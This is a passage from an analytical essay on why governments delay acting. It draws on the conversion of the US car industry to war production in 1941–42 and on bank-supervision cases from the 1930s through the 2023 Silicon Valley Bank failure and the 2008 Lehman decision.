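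The Office of Production Management (OPM) replaced most of the commission in January 1941, with Knudsen and Hillman running it together. When reporters asked why there was no single head, Roosevelt answered, "I have a single, responsible head; his name is Knudsen and Hillman." The office could "survey, analyze, and summarize" what the Army and Navy said they needed, but it could not change their figures or sign their contracts. *Laying Administrative Foundations*, by the Budget Bureau's historians, describes priorities as OPM's chief operating power and says the office did not have to use that power extensively until late 1941. At the time, people disagreed about whether it needed to do so sooner.

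In April 1941 Roosevelt created a rival to OPM, the Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply, under the economist Leon Henderson. It could not control prices. It could decide how civilians should share the materials left over from defence, but OPM had to issue the orders. Businessmen filled most of the key posts at OPM, while Henderson's staff came mainly from the civil service and universities. Although Henderson's office was supposed to look after civilians, it pressed hardest for cuts in civilian production.

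Roosevelt dealt with the quarrel on 28 August by putting a new board, the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board, above both offices. Its executive director, Donald Nelson, worked under Knudsen in another job but was arguably his superior on the board. In January 1942, a month after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt replaced this arrangement with the War Production Board, which was led by Nelson and had authority to restrict civilian industry as a whole.

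### A record year for cars

Car makers had little reason to want defence work in 1941. By Wanek's figures they sold about 3.8 million cars that year, nearly twice as many as in 1938. They used more steel, rubber, plate glass, nickel and lead than any other civilian industry, and early in the programme only 8 per cent of their workers had moved to defence production. Executives worried that they would lose civilian customers if they converted factories while demand was high, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. New tools for tanks or aircraft would also have little use once the emergency ended.

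On 17 April 1941 Knudsen called the manufacturers together and proposed that they cut output by 20 per cent from August. They largely agreed, and the cut was not very painful. Time magazine expected production in the 1941 model year to reach 5.2 million cars and trucks, so a 20 per cent cut would leave about 4.16 million, a figure the industry had beaten in only six years of its history. The three biggest firms took a cut of 21.5 per cent, medium-sized firms took 15 per cent, and small ones took none.

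Henderson's office thought this was far too little and announced a compulsory 50 per cent cut without consulting OPM. After much argument, Knudsen announced his own compulsory cut. Wanek, following two earlier histories, puts it at 43 per cent for the year from August 1941, but notes that a third gives 50 per cent. Time also reported 50 per cent, which would have left 2.15 million cars. The cut in the first four months was to be only 26.5 per cent, so most of the reduction would have come in 1942.

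OPM went slowly because its officials feared putting car workers out of work before defence contracts were ready to employ them. They also did not know the country's total military requirements, because the services controlled those figures. But this uncertainty was also a reason to start early. New machine tools took six to twelve months to arrive, so a firm that waited for exact requirements before converting would start production up to a year after it got them.

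Early estimates of how much of the car industry's plant could be converted ranged from 15 to 50 per cent, with the industry's own estimates at the low end. Robert Patterson, the under-secretary of war, later told a Senate committee under Harry Truman that the car makers had supplied inaccurate data. The committee noted that the car makers changed their minds about what could be converted only after the government had made it impossible to build cars. Wanek finds no direct evidence that they misled anyone deliberately. Even honest engineers may underestimate what a plant can do when their employer would prefer not to find out, and the government had no independent survey good enough to correct the industry's estimates.

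The Office of Production Management froze sales of new cars on 1 January 1942, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*, on a site for history teachers. At its first meeting that month, the War Production Board ordered manufacturers to stop making passenger cars once they had filled their January quotas. They made none from February 1942 until October 1945. The industry's defence work grew by 46 per cent in the first two months, and by July about 95 per cent of the industry was working on defence. The head of the manufacturers' association declared that the industry was in the war "all the way", which Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II* calls disingenuous after the boom of 1941.

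### The Reuther plan

In December 1940, while car makers were enjoying that boom, the union official Walter Reuther proposed using their spare capacity to build aircraft. Reuther, a former tool- and die-maker at Ford, ran the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers. Reuther (1940), in *Speeches; Aircraft Production*, told radio listeners that over a year the industry worked at half its maximum capacity and that the other half could make planes. Many of its toolmakers were also partly idle. He planned to pool machines and skilled workers across companies and, after six months of preparation, build 500 fighters a day. A board with equal numbers from labour, management and government would run the plan.

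Reuther had taken the idea informally to Hillman that summer, after the fall of France, and Hillman liked it, according to an article among the union papers in *Debate; Reuther Plan ‑ WPR and C.E. Wilson*. Roosevelt said publicly that officials were studying the plan seriously, as the Auckland Star (1940) reported from Washington, but Time described his treatment of it as a "polite brush-off". The Advisory Commission and the car makers made no public comment, though Time credited the car makers with inspiring hostile press stories.

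*Plan Too Ambitious?* (Auckland Star, 1941) reports that defence experts called the plan impractical because there were not enough machine tools or aluminium, and because the government had already assigned car plants to other defence work. These were serious objections. Ford later had to design 8,128 new machine tools just to make aircraft engines. At 500 planes a day, the plan promised about 150,000 a year, half of all the aircraft the United States built between July 1940 and July 1945. Fighters are simpler to build than bombers, but the target still looks out of reach.

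Knudsen was already bringing car firms into aircraft production. In the autumn of 1940 he told 69 industry leaders in Detroit that they would make parts for 12,000 additional bombers, as Time reported. So the disagreement was over who would direct the work, and whether car production would have to give way to it. Knudsen's scheme left management in control and added aircraft work on top of civilian production. Socialist Project's *System Change, Class War, and the WW2 Economic Conversion Experience*, an essay from the political left, argues that business and Roosevelt rejected labour's plans because they would have made unions equal partners in running industry.

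The government had good technical reasons to reject the proposal for 500 planes a day, but not to drop the matter. It could have sent its own engineers to count idle machines, or tried pooling tools in one city. Employers' dislike of sharing control, rather than the experts' objections, explains why it did neither.

### Aluminium

Aluminium supply raised a similar problem at an earlier stage of production. Aircraft makers needed far more aluminium than peacetime buyers had, and until 1941 Alcoa made all the country's new aluminium. Industry and officials had spent the 1930s worrying about surpluses, and many of them now feared that extra smelters would stand idle after the emergency. The number of smelters needed also depended on whether America would enter the war, and the country was divided over that.

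OPM first responded by rationing aluminium. Order M-1, which took effect on 22 March 1941, made producers fill defence orders first and told them in what sequence to fill the rest. Similar controls on copper, steel, nickel and rubber followed. The controls protected firms from liability to civilian customers whose contracts they broke by putting defence orders first. But rationing could not add smelting capacity, so the government had to build smelters at public expense. After the war it sold many of them to Alcoa's new competitors.

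Henderson's allies blamed the businessmen at OPM for the slow expansion of capacity. The Budget Bureau's historians thought there was some truth in the charge, but they also found that OPM's leaders had been well ahead of the Army and Navy in estimating what defence would need. Those at OPM who doubted the need for expansion were mostly in lower positions. This does not fit well with a simple account in which business resisted expansion and the military pushed for it.

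### Paying firms to convert

The government got factories built mainly by spending money. From June to December 1940, officials awarded almost $10.5 billion in defence contracts, which came with several inducements, but firms had delivered very little by the end of the year.

Under a cost-plus contract, the government repaid what a firm spent and added a profit. This suited products that nobody had mass-produced before, such as new tanks and bombers, because neither side could predict the cost. But the firm had little reason to economise, and EBSCO's *United States Begins Mobilization for World War II* blames these contracts for the waste that Truman's committee later investigated.

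To attract private capital, the government offered tax write-offs that let a firm deduct the cost of a new defence plant from its taxable profits over five years instead of twenty. On a $10 million plant, that meant deducting $2 million a year instead of $500,000 while wartime profits were high. The administration announced the policy in the summer of 1940, as *Time* reported, but Congress did not pass it until October because Roosevelt insisted on combining it with a tax on excess profits. Critics accused business of a "strike of capital", meaning that firms were refusing defence work until they got their terms. According to *Laying Administrative Foundations*, the charge was "not without some color of truth".

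Private capital paid for a minority of the new war plants. The Defense Plant Corporation, which the government set up in August 1940, built factories and leased them to companies to run. It financed $1.53 billion of factories for the War Department, including $767 million for car makers' projects. By October 1941 the car industry planned to do 62 per cent of its defence work in new government-funded plants and 38 per cent in converted ones. The corporation also bought machine tools in advance, which reassured small toolmakers who feared cancelled orders.

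Companies also lent executives to the government. They were known as dollar-a-year men because the government paid them a dollar to make their service legal, and most remained on their companies' payrolls. Knudsen knew which firms could solve a production problem and could get their presidents on the telephone. But these men were also judging how much to ask of industries they expected to return to.

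The inducements were good at getting new plants built, which would have been hard to do by order. They were much worse at getting firms to give up profitable business, because a company could accept a government factory and keep making cars in its own.

### Plant seizures

The government did use force before Pearl Harbor, mainly in labour disputes. On 5 June 1941 workers struck at North American Aviation's fighter and trainer plant in California while federal mediators were still considering their case. Four days later Roosevelt ordered the Army to take over the plant. In August the Navy took over a shipyard in Kearny, New Jersey, whose owners had rejected the mediators' terms on union membership.

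At the end of October 1941, 2,100 soldiers occupied Air Associates, an aircraft parts maker in Bendix, New Jersey. Time reported that Roosevelt was convinced the company's president had defied the mediators, the Office of Production Management and the War Department for months. Of the three plant seizures that year, one broke a strike and two overrode an employer.

The federal government seized companies during labour disputes more than four dozen times in the Second World War, according to *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020). Seizures for other reasons were rarer, such as the Navy's takeover of Brewster Aeronautical in April 1942 because of bad management. Few seizures involved owners who flatly refused to make what the government ordered, probably partly because the contracts paid well and partly because owners who refused could lose the plant.

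Section 9 was written for those owners, but the government came to use it against disruptions of production. In *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (1944), a case over a maker of radio tubes, the seizure order cited section 9 and gave a "labor disturbance" as the reason. By then the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 clearly covered such cases, but Roosevelt had seized the North American plant in June 1941, before Congress passed that law.

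The best-known seizure shows how compulsion could hurt the government politically. Sewell Avery, head of the mail-order firm Montgomery Ward, refused to renew a union contract or obey the National War Labor Board. His company had obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings by calling itself essential to the war, but its lawyers argued that its main business had nothing to do with the war. In April 1944 soldiers carried Avery out of his office, and the photograph ran on front pages across the country. About 60 per cent of Americans polled by Gallup called the seizure a mistake. Officials returned the company within two weeks but seized parts of it again in December. The government lost in the district court and won on appeal, but the war ended before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

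### What historians dispute

In *Arsenal of World War II* (2004), Koistinen argues that an alliance of big corporations and the military largely controlled mobilisation and left New Deal reformers and unions with little influence. The refusal of Reuther's plan and the unused powers of the Advisory Commission fit his account well. In *Destructive Creation* (2016), Mark Wilson emphasises the state's role. The government owned plants, audited profits, set priorities and seized firms, and executives resented this so much that they campaigned to give private enterprise the credit for victory. Wilson's argument is stronger for the whole war and Koistinen's for 1940 and 1941. They conflict less than they seem to, because a government can pay for most of the factories and still let firms decide when to stop making cars.

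Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) gives the credit to Knudsen and other industrialists, who knew how to organise mass production and needed the government mainly to remove obstacles. A book reviewer in Financial History (2012) defends Knudsen's approach of building a network of contractors that could sustain itself over the long term, instead of aiming for a set number of planes by a set date. There is good evidence for this view. By July 1943 more than 22,000 companies in 43 states were working on the car industry's defence contracts, and no ministry could have designed that network from Washington. But the government carried most of the financial risk, and voluntary agreement had produced only a mild cut in car output. Herman explains the firms' high output after conversion better than their delay in converting.

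In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), Alexander Field argues that manufacturing productivity fell during the war because firms switched abruptly to unfamiliar products and suffered shortages, hoarding and interruptions. Wanek's examples are consistent with this. Ford spent 290,000 hours of labour on retooling for early changes to a single bomber, and companies hoarded machine tools that other plants needed. In the summer and autumn of 1942, conflicting military priorities used up materials and briefly shut down scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds. If Field is right, critics of the delay cannot assume that commanding industry in 1940 would have brought the output of 1943 forward by three years. But his argument can also support acting earlier, because a gradual conversion over 1941 might have been less wasteful than the rush of 1942.

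### Which explanations fit

Legal doubt explains little of the delay. It was an obstacle to rationing materials among civilian users until 31 May 1941, but the ban on cars came seven months later. Roosevelt also took a bigger legal risk by seizing North American Aviation's plant than he would have taken by cutting off the car makers' steel.

Ideology does not explain the president's conduct either, since he drafted men, seized plants, and was willing to spend public money on factories. It may better explain the conduct of some of the people under him. Many business and financial men hated the idea of government-owned plants, and the federal lending agency wavered for some time before agreeing to own any.

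Weak capacity explains much of the slow growth in arms output. Nobody had reliable totals of what the services wanted, tools were scarce, and the system for distributing materials did not work well until 1943. Weak capacity does not explain the delay in halting car production, since the government needed no new factories or inspectors to tell a handful of companies to stop. Roosevelt was also partly responsible for that weakness, because he had repeatedly refused to create a strong central agency.

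Business power has its best support as an explanation for delay in the case of the car industry. The government got its information from the car firms, put their executives in charge, and accepted a first cut in production that hardly hurt them. But the evidence does not show that business had a veto. Knudsen pressed the armed services to ask for more, and car makers lost the argument within weeks of Pearl Harbor. Their success in 1941 is hard to attribute to what Culpepper calls quiet politics, because newspapers covered the fight over car production all year.

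Roosevelt also had political reasons for caution. On 12 August 1941 the House of Representatives voted 203 to 202 to keep drafted men in the Army. The Budget Bureau's historians write that Roosevelt postponed many domestic questions until Congress had settled that one, and he created the new allocations board sixteen days after the vote. It is hard to say whether he was avoiding blame or taking reasonable care to protect a fragile majority. The usual defence, that he moved as fast as the public would let him, is open to doubt, because the same historians judged that the public was probably ahead of its government on aid to Britain.

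Pearl Harbor changed the law, public opinion, military demand and the agencies at almost the same time, so the sudden end of the delay does not show which of these had been holding the government back. We also cannot observe what would have happened if the United States had commanded its industry in 1940. Victory shows only that the country could survive the delay with two oceans around it, idle workers to draw on and allies already fighting. The government could also count what it was buying, and after December 1941 hardly anyone disputed the danger.

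The seizures of 1941 are a better test of peacetime behaviour because they came before the United States declared war. When a strike stopped one aircraft plant, Roosevelt sent in the Army after four days, with weaker legal authority than he had over car production. The stoppage was visible, the lost planes were easy to count, and he could take the plant without confronting a whole industry. Car makers that kept building cars also left the country with fewer planes, but nobody could identify the particular planes that had gone unbuilt.

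## Bank regulators and central banks, 1933–2023

Bank supervisors have often been slow to act, even though they can inspect a bank's books. This suggests that governments do not hold back mainly because they know too little about an industry, as officials did about car making in 1941. Yet the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, has also designed and announced a new lending programme within a weekend.

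Much of the evidence comes from people explaining their own actions afterwards, in memoirs, testimony and official inquiries. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009, had the power to subpoena documents, and it interviewed hundreds of people about the crisis of 2007–2009. By then the witnesses knew how the crisis had ended, and many had reputations to protect.

Banking crises have a warning phase and an acute phase. In the warning phase, supervisors find faults in a bank that is still open and paying its debts. In the acute phase, depositors or lenders are pulling out their money, and the bank may not open the next morning.

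### Savings and loan associations in the 1980s

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and made long-term home loans at fixed rates. When interest rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old mortgages. At market prices, most thrifts were insolvent. Their regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, could have closed the worst of them. Instead it cut the minimum capital requirement from 5 per cent to 4 per cent in 1980 and to 3 per cent in 1982, and loosened its accounting rules. Choosing not to act against a firm when the rules allow it is called forbearance.

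The Bank Board had practical reasons to delay closing insolvent thrifts. Closing a thrift meant paying its insured depositors, and in 1983 closing all the insolvent ones would have cost roughly $25 billion, while the insurance fund had about $6 billion. Interest rates might also fall, and when they did, some thrifts recovered.

Thrifts that did not recover had a strong incentive to gamble. Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million. If the regulator closes it, the owners get nothing and the insurance fund loses $5 million. If it stays open, the owners can put the money into a property scheme with an even chance of turning the assets into $110 million or $70 million. The scheme loses money on average, but the owners gain $10 million if it succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails. The fund's expected loss rises from $5 million to $15 million.

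Thrift owners also had allies in Congress. In April 1987 five senators who had received political contributions from Charles Keating met regulators about his thrift, Lincoln Savings. Examiners in San Francisco recommended seizing it that spring, but the Bank Board moved the case to Washington and did not seize Lincoln until April 1989. Also in 1987, Congress gave the insurance fund authority to borrow $10.8 billion, less than the $15 billion that the Reagan administration wanted, and told regulators to be patient with some weak thrifts. Regulators' weak capacity was a real obstacle, but it lasted partly because of the industry's influence. The thrift crisis eventually cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

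Forbearance does not always end this way. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, kept a group of weak savings banks open through the same years with a form of paper capital, and most survived. The FDIC watched these few banks closely, whereas the Bank Board had hundreds of insolvent thrifts and loosened its rules for all of them.

The agency that disposed of the failed thrifts' assets had too little time and staff to sell them one by one, so it had private firms bundle home loans into securities. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, this also helped expand the market for mortgages that did not qualify for a government-sponsored guarantee.

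### Binding regulators to act

Congress responded to the thrift disaster with the FDIC Improvement Act of December 1991, which tried to take away regulators' choice over whether to act. Its rules on "prompt corrective action" sort banks into five categories by their capital ratios, and each step down brings compulsory restrictions. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and its regulator must limit its growth. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets, the regulator normally has 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship. The regulator can choose another course only if the FDIC agrees and the two agencies document why it would be better.

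The same law requires an agency's inspector general to investigate when a bank failure costs the insurance fund a large sum. A regulator who delays can therefore expect someone to examine that decision later, which increases the blame for doing nothing.

Prompt corrective action works only if a bank's capital figures are accurate, and they tend to fall only after the bank is in trouble. Banks record losses only after loans have gone bad, and managers have reasons to delay recording them. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund after 2008. By the time a bank's capital ratio triggered the rules, it was often too late to save the bank.

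### Abusive mortgages, 1994–2008

The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act (HOEPA) of 1994 restricted certain high-cost loans and provided that the Fed "shall prohibit" mortgage practices it found unfair or deceptive. This power covered every mortgage lender in the country, including those that were not banks, so legal doubt is a weak explanation for what followed.

By June 2000, when the Treasury and the federal housing department published a joint report on predatory lending, North Carolina had already passed a law against it. The Fed tightened its rules in December 2001, but only for a narrow set of expensive loans. Its economists expected the share of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit) covered by HOEPA to rise from 12 per cent to as much as 38 per cent. But lenders adjusted their rates and fees to stay just below the new limits, and by late 2005 the rules covered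 about 1 per cent of subprime loans.

The Fed knew how some lenders behaved by 2004, when it fined Citigroup $70 million for lending violations. But it did not use HOEPA broadly until 14 July 2008, when it banned lenders from making higher-priced loans without considering whether the borrower could repay. That was about eight years after the June 2000 report and 15 months after New Century, a large subprime lender, went bankrupt in April 2007. The main rules took effect in October 2009, long after the subprime market had collapsed.

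Fed officials gave the Commission several reasons. Scott Alvarez, the Fed's general counsel, described a mindset that markets should police themselves unless somebody had already identified a problem. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed until 2006, thought that fraud called for law enforcement rather than more regulation. Officials also worried that broad rules would cut off credit to honest borrowers, which is a respectable reason for caution but a weaker reason for not collecting information. Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor, had suggested around 2000 that the Fed examine the mortgage companies that banks owned. Greenspan did not favour this, partly because he feared borrowers would take an examination as a seal of approval.

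Of the explanations tested here, this case best supports ideology. Alvarez was describing his own institution's beliefs, and he had little to gain by doing so. Business power may have mattered too, because lenders were following mortgage rules in 2001 and few voters were. But the Commission's witnesses mostly described officials who agreed with the industry without being pressured, the kind of influence that Lindblom thought would leave no trace.

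The Commission's conclusions called the Fed's inaction a "pivotal failure" because the Fed alone had the power to set standards for all mortgages (quoted in HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*). Ben Bernanke, who succeeded Greenspan, told the Commission that this was the Fed's most severe failure in the crisis. Greenspan (2010), in *Testimony of Alan Greenspan*, traced the crisis back to 1989 and the end of the Cold War.

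The commissioners split six to four, with the Democratic appointees in the majority. One dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy and accused the majority of using its powers to seek only facts that supported its assumptions about deregulation and greed. His objection concerns how much the Fed's inaction contributed to the crisis, not the dates of the Fed's rules or what Alvarez said about them.

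In a similar case, the Office of Thrift Supervision identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual and its subprime subsidiary, Long Beach, from 2004 to 2008, according to the Senate subcommittee report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The office did not use its enforcement tools to make the thrift fix them. Washington Mutual was the office's largest source of fees, so the agency's budget depended on the firm it was examining.

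### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds behind them. Its parent group grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, one of the Fed's 12 regional Reserve Banks, supervised the bank. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and California's banking regulator closed the bank the next day.

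Seven weeks later the Fed published a review of its own conduct. Its *Executive Summary* reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar firms. A finding is a written demand that a bank fix a fault. Supervisors can go further by lowering the bank's rating or taking enforcement action, which ranges from a negotiated memorandum to a formal order.

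| Date | What supervisors saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | Faults in managing interest rate risk, in three successive examinations | Gave written or spoken advice; made no formal finding until November 2022 |
| 2021 | Faults in information technology | Told the bank to expect a memorandum, then dropped it |
| November 2021 | Basic weaknesses in planning for withdrawals | Issued six findings; left the rating unchanged |
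| From July 2022 | Repeated failures of the bank's own liquidity stress tests | Treated the shortfall as "operational", though it broke a regulation |
| August 2022 | Ineffective risk management | Made the first downgrade since 2017 |
| August 2022 to March 2023 | Weaknesses across the firm | Spent over seven months on a memorandum that never reached the bank |

On 14 February 2023, staff briefed the Fed's Board of Governors on the effect of rising interest rates and named Silicon Valley Bank as an example of a firm with significant risks. The supervisors therefore had warnings, although they underrated some of the dangers.

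Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure in earlier years to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting. No written policy required this. They dropped the technology memorandum because they felt policymakers would not pursue it. In November 2021 they hesitated to lower a rating that colleagues had confirmed as satisfactory that July. The San Francisco supervisors had the authority to change some ratings themselves, but in practice they sought agreement from the Board's staff, who also had to approve any enforcement action against a bank of this size.

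Limited supervisory capacity also played a part. Scheduled supervision hours for the bank fell by more than 40 per cent from 2017 to 2020, while the bank was growing fast. From 2016 to 2022 the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3 per cent as the banking sector's assets grew by 37 per cent. But the San Francisco team grew from about 8 people to 20 in 2021, and most of the delay came after that. The Fed's inspector general, whose office had to review the failure under the 1991 law, found that the Fed had handled the bank's move to the large-bank team badly (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

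Staffing seems a better explanation for the failure of Signature Bank in New York, which regulators closed two days later. JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO Release Reports* explains that the FDIC was the bank's main federal supervisor. The FDIC's reviewers found that since 2020 about 40 per cent of the posts for examining large banks in its New York region had been vacant or held by temporary staff.

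Prompt corrective action did not require supervisors to act at Silicon Valley Bank, because its official capital ratios remained healthy. Capital rules let a bank of its size leave unrealised losses on its securities out of its regulatory capital calculations. By the time it failed, those losses exceeded its capital, according to a later review summarised in Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). Any automatic trigger, including those that some people propose for AI, depends on a measurement that the regulated firm may help produce.

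### Rival reviews of the same failure

The 2023 review blamed part of the delay on a change of policy under Randal Quarles, a Trump appointee who was the Fed's vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021. Michael Barr, who led the review, was President Biden's appointee to the same post. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on bankregblog, called the conclusions about this change the most interesting in the review and also "the most nebulous". In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), a critic argued instead that supervisors had concentrated on the bank's processes and neglected the risks that could destroy it.

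Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, then commissioned a new review from an outside firm, Starling. The Fed's announcement, *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, described Barr's review as internal, limited in scope and done quickly by staff. Bowman presented Starling's first findings in September 2026. She said supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022 but worked in a "long-standing culture of risk aversion". *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports Starling's conclusion that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly. Starling cleared both Quarles and the 2018 law that had loosened the rules for banks of this size.

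In testimony that the Fed published on 30 November 2026, Bowman described Starling's second set of findings. Starling found that staff had taken substantial action but had not solved the problems, because responsibility was divided between the Board and the Reserve Banks. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) adds that the four people who had done the vice chair's job disagreed about its powers. Three described them as executive, and one thought authority was shared across a federation.

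There are reasons to be wary of both sides. Barr's review faulted his predecessor, and Bowman's cleared the looser rules that she had voted for as a governor. In a June 2026 letter, senators objected that Starling appeared to have close ties to Quarles (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The Fed has not released Starling's full report. The first instalment may rest on little new evidence, since it mainly reassessed three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026).

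The record fits a mixture of causes, though the dates are only limited evidence. Staff already found it risky to act, and signals from the top made it riskier. After Quarles gave up the post in October 2021, supervisors issued more findings and made a downgrade in 2022. But the seven months of drafting fell almost entirely in Barr's time, which suggests that Quarles's policies were not the whole explanation. Staff also dropped the technology memorandum in 2021 because of what they expected policymakers to want. In the decision model above, both the existing risk and the signals from the top would raise the threshold for acting.

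The Fed has also been slow to punish Silicon Valley Bank's executives. In March 2026, three years after the collapse, two senior Democrats in Congress complained that it had still not used its power to fine them (Bloomberg Law, *Bowman Queried Over SVB Executives Probe by Sen. Warren*, 2026).

### Closing the banks in 1933

Even in the acute phase of a crisis, when a bank is already failing, officials do not always act. On 14 February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed every bank in his state, and the panic spread. President Herbert Hoover had lost the November election to Franklin Roosevelt but would remain in office until 4 March. His advisers suggested that he might be able to close the country's banks under section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which let the president control foreign exchange dealings and gold hoarding. Nobody had used it that way before, and Hoover's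 attorney general doubted that it was a safe legal basis for doing so in peacetime.

Hoover was willing to act if Roosevelt publicly agreed. Roosevelt refused and told him he was free to act alone. On the night of 3 March the Federal Reserve Board urged a national bank holiday, but Hoover would not proclaim one in his last hours as president. By the morning of the inauguration, governors in most states, including New York, had closed or restricted their banks.

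Roosevelt closed all the country's banks early on 6 March under section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act. Officials who had stayed on from Hoover's Treasury had helped prepare the plan. Congress approved the proclamation retroactively on 9 March, in a law that also let the government reopen sound banks under licence. Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio on 12 March, and the first banks reopened the next day. Within two weeks the public had returned more than half of the currency it had hoarded.

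Hoover and Roosevelt had the same statute, the same panic and many of the same officials, so weak capacity cannot explain why only Roosevelt acted. Legal doubt can explain part of the difference, since only Roosevelt had a friendly Congress to ratify what he did. But Hoover also wanted Roosevelt to promise a balanced budget and a sound currency in return. He had asked for this in mid-February, and he wrote privately to a Republican senator that such a promise would ratify his own administration's programme.

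Roosevelt had no legal power until 4 March, and he used it within two days of getting it. His conduct before then also looks like blame avoidance. An industrialist told Hoover that Rexford Tugwell, one of Roosevelt's advisers, expected the banks to collapse within days and was content for Hoover to take the blame. This is hearsay, and Hoover was ready to believe it.

### Lehman Brothers: the case that the Fed could have lent

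Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which dates from 1932, allows emergency loans to firms other than ordinary banks. The Fed seldom used this power before March 2008, when it did so to help rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns and to open the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which made overnight loans to securities dealers. That September another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, ran out of cash. The Fed did not rescue it, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

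Bernanke has said that the law left the Fed no choice. Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, disputes this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016), drawing on Lehman's accounts, the Commission's files and the report of Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate.

His argument starts with section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which in 2008 required "unusual and exigent circumstances". Almost everyone agrees these existed. The section also required that a loan be "secured to the satisfaction of the Reserve Bank" making it. The Fed's lawyers took this to mean that the lender had to be fairly confident of repayment, but the borrower did not have to be solvent.

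Ball also examines Lehman's reported balance sheet, which showed assets of about $600 billion and liabilities of $572 billion, leaving $28 billion of equity. Other financial firms thought Lehman had overvalued its property and private equity investments by $15 billion to $30 billion. Subtracting that leaves equity between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion, so Lehman was close to the border of insolvency.

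A firm with no equity can still have plenty of collateral, because some of its debts are not due yet. In the worst run Ball can imagine, every creditor who can demand money does so at once, and Lehman cannot sell anything. On realistic valuations it had about $570 billion of assets and the same amount of liabilities, of which $115 billion was unsecured debt not due for at least a year. In billions of dollars:

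largest possible loan = 570 − 115 = 455

collateral left over = 570 − 455 = 115

Lehman would have had about 25 per cent more collateral than it needed. Ball thinks Lehman probably needed much less, about $88 billion for weeks or months, and had at least $131 billion of assets that the Fed's existing facility for dealers would have accepted. As a check, he notes that the Fed lent Lehman's New York brokerage between $20 billion and $28 billion for a few days after the parent company failed.

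Fed staff had studied Lehman's funding since March, but Ball found little discussion of the firm's collateral before the bankruptcy and none of legal obstacles under section 13(3). On Sunday 14 September, Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, told Lehman's executives that the firm had to go into bankruptcy. The Fed had no power to order this, but it refused to let Lehman's London brokerage borrow from the dealers' facility and limited the New York brokerage's collateral to assets it had held on Friday 12 September. A week later the Fed opened the facility to the London brokerages of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch.

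### The officials' reply

Bernanke, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, have all defended the decision not to rescue Lehman in memoirs or testimony. Bernanke told the Commission that he could have saved Lehman only by breaking the law. The Fed could lend against collateral, but it could not guarantee a firm's debts or put capital into it. He said that the New York Fed had looked at Lehman's finances and found the demands for cash far exceeded the available collateral. On this view, a loan would have paid the first creditors to withdraw their money, and the firm would still have failed.

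The officials also say that the firms they rescued differed from Lehman. JPMorgan Chase was willing to buy Bear Stearns and stand behind its debts. The insurer AIG, which the Fed rescued on 16 September with a loan of up to $85 billion, owned valuable insurance companies that it could pledge as collateral. Lehman had no buyer left after British regulators declined to let Barclays complete a purchase without a shareholder vote.

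Bernanke's early statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that the government lacked the power to save Lehman. On 23 September 2008 he told Congress that officials had "declined to commit public funds" to the firm and had judged that investors had had time to prepare. He first said on 7 October that Lehman lacked collateral. Paulson had told reporters on the day of the bankruptcy that he "never once considered" it appropriate to risk taxpayers' money on Lehman. Both men later said they had been deliberately vague because admitting that the government had no power to save an investment bank could have started a run on the next one.

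That explanation is plausible for public statements, since officials who want to calm a market often avoid saying what they cannot do. But it does not explain the silence in the internal record, which two investigations with subpoena power had searched. The Commission asked Bernanke for the size of the shortfall in dollars, and he did not supply it. Baxter testified that a loan to the parent company "was never seriously considered". If that is true, officials probably did not reject the loan on legal grounds.

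Ball's evidence is weaker on whether a loan would have saved Lehman. His worst case assumes that a lender would have accepted a $570 billion valuation for assets that nobody could sell at a known price. If those assets had lost more than about 20 per cent of their value, they would not have covered the loan. The smaller loan of $88 billion had a larger margin, because its collateral could have lost about a third of its value and still covered it. Officials also had only hours that Sunday to assess what Ball studied for years.

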